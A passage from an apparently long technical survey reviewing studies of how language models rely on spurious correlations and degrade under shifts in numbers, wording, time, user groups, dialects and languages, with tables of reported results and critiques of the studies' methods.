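A better criterion seems to be who controls the wording, because that determines what a developer can do about the problem. A developer whose system uses a fixed template can try several candidates on labelled examples and keep the best, as they would with tuning runs. A prompt that AutoPrompt finds belongs in the same group, since a program has fitted it to data. When customers write the prompts, the developer can't choose the wording and needs to test the system on a sample of their prompts.

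## Shortcuts that prompted models bring from training or take from the prompt

Most people write their prompts by hand and add a few demonstrations at most, but a prompted model can still rely on spurious correlations, because its pretraining text and instruction-tuning data both contain accidental patterns. The prompt can also introduce them. Weber and colleagues found that the source of ordinary demonstrations hardly affected a prompted model's accuracy, but a prompt can contain a much more obvious pattern than those demonstrations do.

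### Common numbers and common answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public 800-gigabyte text collection that their three GPT-style models had learned from. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50. A model that can multiply should not need to have read the number 24 especially often. Their measure was:

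performance gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of first numbers − accuracy on the least common 10%

These are the results for the largest model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In the last two rows, "#" replaced the name of the operation, so the model had to infer it from the demonstrations:

| Task | Accuracy, 2 demonstrations | Gap | Accuracy, 16 demonstrations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
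| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication, "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition, "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. More demonstrations did not close the gap between common and rare numbers, and in the "#" tasks they widened it, because they mostly improved results on common numbers. The gap nearly disappeared when the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

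These are correlations, and some of the gap is probably due to difficulty, since small or round numbers are easier to multiply as well as more common. Difficulty is a less natural explanation for neighbours such as 24 and 23, where accuracy differed by more than 20 points.

Models do not always do better on text they saw in training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about cause and effect, some drawn from the Pile and others from newer text. For models trained on the Pile, accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Many of these models scored close to chance, however, so this is weak evidence against a frequency effect.

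McCoy, who also led the work on HANS, made a more general prediction with Yao and other colleagues in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that models trained to predict the next word should do better when the task, the answer or the input is common in internet text, even if the right answer does not depend on probability. One of their eleven tasks was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something "not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

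The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. In reversing a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. The probability of the input had a smaller effect.

Bayes' rule suggests why this happens:

p(message | code) ∝ p(code | message) × p(message)

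For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message but one, so the second factor makes no difference. But suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly and scores a wrong message as fitting half as well as the right one. If the wrong message is ten times more probable as English, it comes out five times more probable overall.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), a study of the verbs "may" and "must", fits this account. It found that models chose a verb's more common meaning only when the context did not make clear which one was intended.

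Training for reasoning reduced these effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Task rarity had a much weaker effect. The model made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately (99.9%) as from the first letters (100%), though the rarer version took far more reasoning tokens. Accuracy differed between common and rare versions of a task only on harder items, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. McCoy, Yao and colleagues suggest remedying these effects by letting models run code. Current agents can often do this, which makes a shift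 cipher trivial.

### Familiar questions with new names and numbers

Another way to look for dependence on pretraining is to change the details of questions that a model may have seen. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems from the public GSM8K test into templates, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also made a version with irrelevant clauses added. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the irrelevant detail is that five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

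The 25 models received eight worked solutions as demonstrations. Here are five of them:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

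For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation above the average for the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. The new versions also have slightly more three-digit answers, so arithmetic errors could explain part of the drop, although two models that the researchers checked could add numbers of this size almost perfectly.

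The drops in the middle column are less certain than they look. A model with a true accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points on 100 questions, so its original score may be high by chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the statistical test should allow for chance in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test, but acknowledge in an appendix that their results would not be significant under those assumptions.

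Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so "use all the numbers" works as a rule in most training text but fails on these questions. Giving the main models tested eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did not help. A few of the added clauses are arguably ambiguous. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader might reasonably leave out the donated ones. But the drops in the last column are far too large to be explained by a few ambiguous clauses.

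Grade-school mathematics problems are no longer a serious test for leading models, which have since improved greatly. More recent evidence of distraction comes from small open models. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) added an irrelevant number to physics problems from 140 families. The probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B gave to its answers were sensitive to the number in 50% of the families, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest effects occurred when the number was close to the right answer, such as 6.9 when the answer was 6.928. Both models were sensitive in 25 families, compared with about 16 expected by chance, so some problems seem prone to this effect whatever the model.

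Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, describe how such patterns could enter during pretraining. A question *X* depends on the events it mentions, *E*, and on its logical structure, *S*, but the right answer *Y* depends only on the structure:

E → X ← S → Y

In training text, certain events tend to appear with certain structures. Lung cancer, for example, usually appears together with smoking, so a model can learn to predict the answer from the events. One remedy replaces each event with a random capital letter before the model reasons about the question. After tuning on 100 such examples, models with about 3 billion parameters beat larger ones on two reasoning benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, CLADDER, has surface shortcuts of its own, which may account for part of the gain.

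### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Instruction tuning can add correlations of its own, because its datasets often phrase thousands of examples in the same few ways. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether models link a sentence pattern to a subject area. By a pattern they mean a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A pattern *t* is spuriously predictive in an area *d* when

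p(t | d) is much larger than p(t)

They built this correlation deliberately by giving each kind of fact from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, its own sentence pattern. For countries, one sentence linked the subject to the answer with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples, then tested the same facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another area.

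They also altered the words within each pattern. One version used synonyms, one used antonyms that reversed or spoiled the meaning, and one used random words with the right parts of speech. A paraphrase kept the meaning and changed the pattern. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Version of the prompt | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 94% | 40% |
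| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the expected answer as often with antonyms as with synonyms, so its answers depended little on what the sentence meant. Scores were low with random words, which shows that the pattern alone was not enough to produce the expected answer. Larger models' scores did not drop any less.

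The design makes some of the drop unavoidable. Shaib and colleagues worded every pattern neutrally, so the words show only that two things are related. A person has a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, and the pattern is the only clue to which one to give, so a model that uses it has learned the training data correctly.

They then looked for the same effect in models they had not tuned, using prompts from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. Nobody could count which patterns each model had seen with which items, so they used accuracy as a stand-in. If a model answered an item correctly with a certain template, that template counted as familiar for the item, and otherwise it counted as coming from another area. With synonyms in the templates, accuracy on a set of tweets labelled for sentiment was as follows:

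| Model | Familiar templates | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

This sorting itself produces a drop, because a template that has just failed on an item will probably fail again when words are swapped for synonyms. Any model sensitive to wording would produce a similar table, whatever it had learned about subject areas. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, since only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these datasets, and they tested no reasoning models. The tuning experiment is good evidence that models can learn such a link, but it is still unclear how often ordinary instruction tuning produces one.

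### A cue planted in the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply the shortcut. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used prompts with four demonstrations and added a cue to the end of each demonstration that had one particular label. The cue was either an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test items with the other label. A model that has learned to associate the cue with the first label will get these items wrong.

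This table shows accuracy on short film reviews (SST-2) for the OPT models, and how many points they lost:

| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Loss, planted word | Loss, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| 13 billion | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 |

Two controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the extra text confused the models. When the cue appeared only in the demonstrations, accuracy changed by less than about 5 points, or up to 6.4 for the weak GPT-2 large. When it appeared only in the test items, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The larger drops occurred only when the cue was in both places. A subtler cue, writing the demonstrations for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, also lowered accuracy.

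Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their results on film reviews support this, but their other results are mixed. On product reviews, the planted sentence lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score by 58.6 points and the 13-billion-parameter model's by 34.6. In a task where models had to extract a film director's name, the larger OPT models' scores mostly fell less than the smallest model's. All the models were GPT-2 or OPT, which are weak by current standards, and the tests did not include natural language inference.

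### Cues in the test item

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024; not the team behind BOSS) put the cues in the test items and left the demonstrations unchanged. Three of their six cues are the rules from HANS. For the other three, they altered MultiNLI items by adding an irrelevant true statement containing a negation (such as "and green is not red") to the hypothesis, repeating a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, or rewriting the premise in biblical English.

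Here are some of the results for two of the stronger models. The HANS column covers only items where a run of words from the premise does not follow from it:

| Model and prompt | MultiNLI | HANS, subsequence | Added negation | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.6 | 73.5 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, three demonstrations | 83.9 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot with reasoning | 81.3 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
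| Gemini-Pro, zero-shot | 76.2 | 48.6 | 53.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini-Pro, three demonstrations | 77.9 | 37.0 | 45.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemini-Pro, zero-shot with reasoning | 72.7 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 60.0 |

Asking models to reason before answering helped with the added negation but made GPT-4 worse on the HANS items. The negation test can also be read differently, because a model might answer "neutral" on the grounds that the premise mentions no colours, which is defensible in a task about what the premise supports.

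Without demonstrations, Llama 2 70B got about half of the non-entailment items in HANS right. With three MultiNLI demonstrations, it answered "entailment" for nearly all the HANS items. Full-overlap items are so rare in MultiNLI that three demonstrations can hardly have taught the model that full overlap means entailment. They may have led it to use a shortcut it already had.

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared prompted models with ordinarily trained classifiers. They divided each test set into groups by label and cue, such as contradictions with and without a negation word, and reported the lowest group accuracy alongside the average. A model that relies on the cue does badly in groups where the cue suggests the wrong label.

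| Dataset | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, worst group | Trained, average | Trained, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (text) | 84.8 | 76.5 | 87.7 | 67.3 |
| Civil Comments (text) | 85.8 | 59.3 | 92.4 | 61.4 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 92.0 | 59.4 | 98.8 | 70.7 |
| CelebA (images) | 81.1 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 54.8 |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that prompted models are no better than trained ones when a spurious correlation drives the shift, but in their own results prompted models were ahead by 9 points on MultiNLI and 23 on CelebA. Only two of their five datasets contain text, and their mathematical explanation applies to models that learn to match images with captions. The text comparison is also between Llama 2 and a much smaller RoBERTa.

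On Civil Comments, where the cue is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women, the zero-shot model lost 26 points in the worst case even though it had never been tuned for the task. Telling it to ignore the cue lowered its worst-group accuracy to 52.8%. Yet the same models could detect the cue with at least 87% accuracy in every group. Setlur and colleagues used those detections to divide a labelled training set into groups, then trained a classifier to do well on the worst one. This raised worst-group accuracy to 77.8% on Civil Comments and 81.3% on MultiNLI.

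### How much a few ordinary demonstrations reveal

These results are compatible with Weber and colleagues' finding. A few ordinary demonstrations rarely reveal an artefact of the whole dataset, whereas Tang and colleagues added their cue to every demonstration that had the chosen label.

Frequency explains only part of the effect. Tang and colleagues found that, in prompts with eight demonstrations, a cue in one demonstration hurt performance more than a cue in four. Their cue was a complete sentence that was unrelated to the review, never occurred with the other label, and reappeared word for word at the end of the test item. Placing it at random positions weakened the effect. A word like "no" has a meaning in its sentence, appears in different positions, and also occurs with other labels, so it gives a much weaker signal even when the prompt contains it.

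Longer prompts should reveal more of a dataset's patterns. A sample of 128 MultiNLI items would include about 43 contradictions, and about three of these would contain the most common contradiction word that Gururangan and colleagues listed. When Setlur and colleagues used 128 demonstrations, average accuracy rose, but worst-group accuracy fell on MultiNLI and hardly changed on Civil Comments. Weber and colleagues used five demonstrations, so their results don't establish that the source of the examples is harmless in a prompt with hundreds of them.

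A prompted model can also fail a challenge set when its demonstrations almost certainly don't contain the relevant cue. In Honda and Oka (2025), *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, GPT-4o scored 91% on SNLI and 88% on HANS when given eight ordinary demonstrations from SNLI. Given eight from Quora Question Pairs, it scored 84% on Quora but only 65% on PAWS. Eight Quora demonstrations have only about a 2% chance of including a pair with exactly the same words, so the weakness on PAWS must come from GPT-4o's training or from a stricter standard of paraphrase in PAWS.

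Honda and Oka also tried demonstrations that included an argument for each possible label. This raised the PAWS score to 71% but lowered the Quora score to 79%. If most PAWS pairs in their test are not paraphrases, answering "no" more often could produce both changes without any better reading of word order.

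## Shifts across time, user groups and languages

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers designed the change by editing items, rewording prompts or choosing a second dataset. Text and users also change without anyone planning it, as new words appear, facts go out of date and new users bring their own ways of writing.

### Prompts logged from a chatbot

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use what they wrote. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and answer from each.

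The study divided the prompts by time, user group and region. It split time into twelve consecutive periods of equal size, which it calls months. It treated each IP address as one person and grouped people by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups. The regions were nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

They then measured how much the prompts differed, using 1,000 from each side. Their main measure, MAUVE, turns prompts into embeddings, sorts these into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in the two sets. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same distribution). Another measure is

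Δ = probability that D(x) ≤ D(y)

where *x* is a random training prompt, *y* is a random new prompt, and D is how typical a prompt is of the training set. A value of 0.5 means no shift, and lower values mean more. The tuned models' own surprise at the new prompts stayed close to what random samples gave. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already made most such text familiar.

The study's 192 pairs of training and test sets, or settings, drew on 27 training sets, and tuning three base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on each gave its 81 models. The paper puts the training data at 4.68 million prompts, but this figure counts a training set again for every setting and base model that uses it:

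(64 × 10,000 + 56 × 10,000 + 72 × 5,000) × 3 = 4,680,000

No single model learned from more than 10,000 prompts.

Each of these models competed against an "oracle", a copy of the same base model tuned on other prompts from the test set's own source. GPT-4o read both models' answers to 100 test prompts per setting and picked the better one:

| Change between training and test | Settings | MAUVE | Oracle better | Oracle worse | Tie |
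|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples of WildChat had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three kinds of shift are real. The paper's "73% average loss" is the average share of comparisons that the oracle won. It does not mean that any score fell by 73%, since a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

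The rows are also hard to compare with one another because their training sets overlap to different degrees. For a test on month 7, an outdated model might be trained on months 0 to 3 and the oracle on months 0 to 7, so much of their training data comes from the same period, whereas the training sets for different user groups or regions have nothing in common. In the month 7 example, the outdated 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. Within the time settings, losses tended to grow with the delay, and the larger Qwen did no better than the smaller one.

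The result for user groups is the strangest, because these groups differ least by MAUVE, yet the oracle almost never lost. The general quality of the training sets can't explain this. Every group served as both training and test data, so if one group's data were simply better, the oracle would have won in one direction and lost in the other. More likely, the oracle did well because it had learned from the same people it was tested on. Heavy users often sent one template many times with small changes, and the split could put prompts from the same writer in both the training and test sets. Seegmiller and Preum also don't report how often a model tuned on one random sample loses to a model tuned on another, which would show how much of the 87% to attribute to the shift.

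The study's models share features with both prompted and task-tuned systems. They answer ordinary prompts on any subject, but they were fine-tuned on earlier users' prompts, so the reference data is known and the shift locus is finetune train–test. The results are a serious warning for a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' messages, but not for one that prompts a general model.

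### Text and facts from after training

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two copies of a 287-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text. One copy's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from 2018 and 2019, the years the test text came from. They compared the copies by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words.

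On a large news collection, the model trained only on older text had a perplexity of 21.3, 16% higher than the 18.4 of the copy trained with recent text. The difference was 6% on a smaller news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts. It grew as the test text got newer, and grew fastest for names and numbers. Larger models also got worse on newer text, and a model trained with recent text could outperform one 60% larger trained without it.

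New words such as "Novichok" were especially hard for the outdated model to predict. Its perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, its perplexity was 76 if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could see, and over 2,700 if it was not. A model can therefore copy information from its input that is missing from its parameters, which is a good reason to put recent documents in a prompt.

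New words are a covariate shift, but a changed fact can be a concept shift, because the same question then has a different right answer. Lazaridou and colleagues give the example of asking whether the United States has ever had a female vice president, for which the right answer changed from no to yes in 2021. Adding the date to the question removes the conflict between the two answers, as adding the product name did for "it doesn't run".

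Changes over time hardly affect performance on some tasks. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) list sentiment in Amazon and Yelp reviews among the cases where a change over time did not reduce performance.

The effect on prediction is still there in recent web text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web collections that begin in 2013. If L(s, t) is the loss of the model from year *s* on text from year *t*, the cost of the mismatch is

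excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The effect grew with the number of years between the training and test text, and it was larger when the test text was the newer of the two.

Results for prompted GPT-5.6 were more mixed. It was less accurate on later items when predicting scientific citations, but more accurate on later items when answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Without a control model like Lazaridou's, nobody can tell whether the items themselves became harder or easier. Either way, the most recent results are the better guide to future performance. Thomas and colleagues predicted the next year's score for 19 open models on 12 datasets, and their average error was about a third smaller when they used the latest year alone than when they averaged all earlier years.

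Prompted models still fail on recent facts, often in ways that differ from an ordinary wrong answer. *TiEBe* (2025), which asked models about notable world events, reports steady accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022 and a clear drop for 2023 to 2025, around the models' training cutoffs. Most of the models also refused far more often to answer questions about these later events, which is usually better than guessing. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a worse failure in models that check whether citations are genuine. On newer papers, the false-positive rates of GPT-5.1 and three other models rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. More recent training data did not reliably help, so being trained on a paper is apparently not enough for a model to recall it.

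Models also repeat answers that used to be right. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, describes an earlier test in which eight large models did much worse on medical questions whose accepted answer had changed, probably because older literature dominates their training data. It also cites evidence that newer models, though more capable, often decline faster on tasks about the future.

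Whether researchers find that accuracy falls after a model's training cutoff can depend on how they write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) evaluated eight leading models on research papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on questions that a language model had written about the same papers. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also finds that many models have several partial cutoffs, from different phases of training, rather than a single one.

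### Dialects and groups of users

An average can hide a group for which a system works badly. If *q* is a group's share of the test items, then

average accuracy = Σ (q × accuracy in the group)

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of one group's messages and 60% of another's. If the second group sends 10% of the messages, average accuracy is 91.5%. If that share grows to 40%, average accuracy falls to 81%, although the classifier's accuracy on each group hasn't changed. Koh and colleagues call this change in proportions a subpopulation shift, and they usually judge models by their performance on the worst group instead of the average.

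For toxic comment detection, *WILDS* reports the lowest accuracy across groups of comments that mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. For Amazon reviews, it reports the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, so a model scores well only if it is accurate for nearly all reviewers. None of the test reviewers appear in the training set, which rules out the advantage that the oracles probably had in the WildChat study. Setlur and colleagues' zero-shot results on a version of the toxicity data showed that prompting does not remove the gaps between groups.

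Language software performed worse on some dialects before large language models existed. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched 59 million tweets to US census data on the neighbourhoods they came from to find tweets likely to be in African American English. A leading grammar parser correctly identified 80.4% of the grammatical relations they checked in tweets associated with white speakers and 64.0% in those associated with African American speakers. They annotated only 100 tweets of each kind by hand, but the difference is too large to be chance. Such errors can have serious consequences. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, cites a translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them" because of a dialect difference.

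To test prompted models, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other people checked that the rewritten problems kept all the necessary information. These are some of the pass rates:

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
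|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% |

About four fifths of GPT-4o's drop in performance comes from the 240 planning problems, where its pass rate fell from 78% to 31%. Its performance on logic problems barely fell. Reasoning reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, and even o1-preview's smaller drop was statistically significant.

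Later studies suggest that the accuracy gap has become small on some tasks, but other differences remain. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that accuracy was only slightly lower on one set of reasoning questions in African American English, but the models' explanations used more tentative language than for the same questions in standard English. According to *DiaLLM* (2026), a modern model correctly interprets "kindly do the needful and prepone the delivery" (Indian English for bringing the delivery forward) but replies in Standard American English.

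*DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying which variety of English a user was writing. The paper argues that such a model cannot reliably understand the request. That conclusion is too strong, since a reader can understand a complaint about a late parcel without knowing where its writer comes from. The finding is better evidence that models can't adapt their replies to a dialect.

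The largest of these studies, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested fluency in general by giving 190,911 variants of real prompts for writing tasks to 34 open models. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt, though they did not copy its misspellings. A classifier with this weakness would give a wrong label, whereas a general model writes a poorer letter. An accuracy score would not measure that difference in quality, and the user may never notice it without seeing what someone else received.

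Dialect still reduces accuracy when a model has to act on a request. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), agents that search and handle email did worse on dialect versions of requests in all three benchmarks, even when they had found the right messages. The model with the best scores on ordinary requests was also affected by the most kinds of variation. The dialect versions used every documented grammatical feature wherever possible, so real messages would probably cause smaller losses.

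Preference training may cause part of the problem. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that reward models scored dialect and standard versions differently on programming, logic and planning tasks. Which version scored higher depended on the task.

### From English to other languages

In early tests of cross-lingual generalisation, models were usually tuned on labelled English examples. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) covers nine tasks and 40 languages, and it tuned multilingual models on English for the seven tasks that needed tuning. On sentence classification and question answering, a multilingual version of BERT scored 21.1 points lower on average in other languages than in English. The gap for XLM-R, a stronger model, was 14.3 points. Translating the test items into English and using an English model gave a gap of 12.9 points, so a good translation system could largely replace the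 multilingual model on these tasks.

Multilingual BERT tended to score higher in languages with more Wikipedia articles, with a correlation of about 0.8 for most tasks. It also made errors on easier items. Of the inference items it got right in English, it got an average of only 71.8% right in translation.

Zero-shot prompting uses no English tuning set, so no task tuning has to transfer from English to other languages. Languages still differ in how well the model learned them, mostly from pretraining. That difference has shrunk a great deal for widely written languages. *MuBench* (2025) found GPT-4o strong across 61 languages, although it did notably worse in Tagalog and Burmese than in English, and somewhat worse in Chinese and German.

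The failure persists for languages with little text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 out of 100 on series of well-supported languages and 75.4 on series of African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Errors build up over several translations, so these scores make any one step look harder than it is, but the well-supported languages went through the same procedure.

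Some apparent performance gaps between languages are caused by flaws in the test. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 at first seemed to lose 17.6% on mathematics problems in French, a language with plenty of training text. Several models did poorly in French but well in Russian, which would be an odd weakness to share. The paper attributes such skewed results to translation errors and details of the scoring. A faulty translation can change a problem's correct answer, which introduces a concept shift the researchers did not intend.

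### What usage logs leave out

Performance and the user population changed together in the logs, but the logs aren't enough to determine which change caused a loss. During WildChat's collection, new users arrived, existing users learned to write longer and more specific prompts, and the OpenAI model that answered them varied. The tuned models were trained on those answers, so if the later answers were better, an oracle with more recent data would write better replies to any prompt, old or new. Some of these causes are also unobservable from the text, in Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael's sense.

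The categories are rough too. Several people can share an IP address, and someone in Moscow who writes to a chatbot in English is not typical of the city's residents. Restricting a log to English can distort it further. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular language-identification program on tweets that were nearly all in English. It labelled 13.2% of the tweets associated with African American speakers as some other language, compared with 7.6% of those associated with white speakers. A filter with this bias removes some of the prompts that would be most useful to a study of user groups. Filters can also let other languages through, and one of the "English" prompts from Paris that Seegmiller and Preum print is in French.

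Rewriting the same request in another dialect avoids most of these problems, because only the dialect changes. But hired writers or programs produce the rewritten requests, which may differ from what real users would write.

Logs also contain messages only from people who kept using the system. The classifier that is right on 95% of one group's messages and 60% of another's has an average accuracy of 91.5% when it receives 900 messages from the first group and 100 from the second. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 93.2%. Other users stay but change how they write. Lin, Mao and colleagues note that dialect speakers may have to switch to standard English to get the full benefit of these systems. Their logged prompts then show no sign of the model's problem with dialect.
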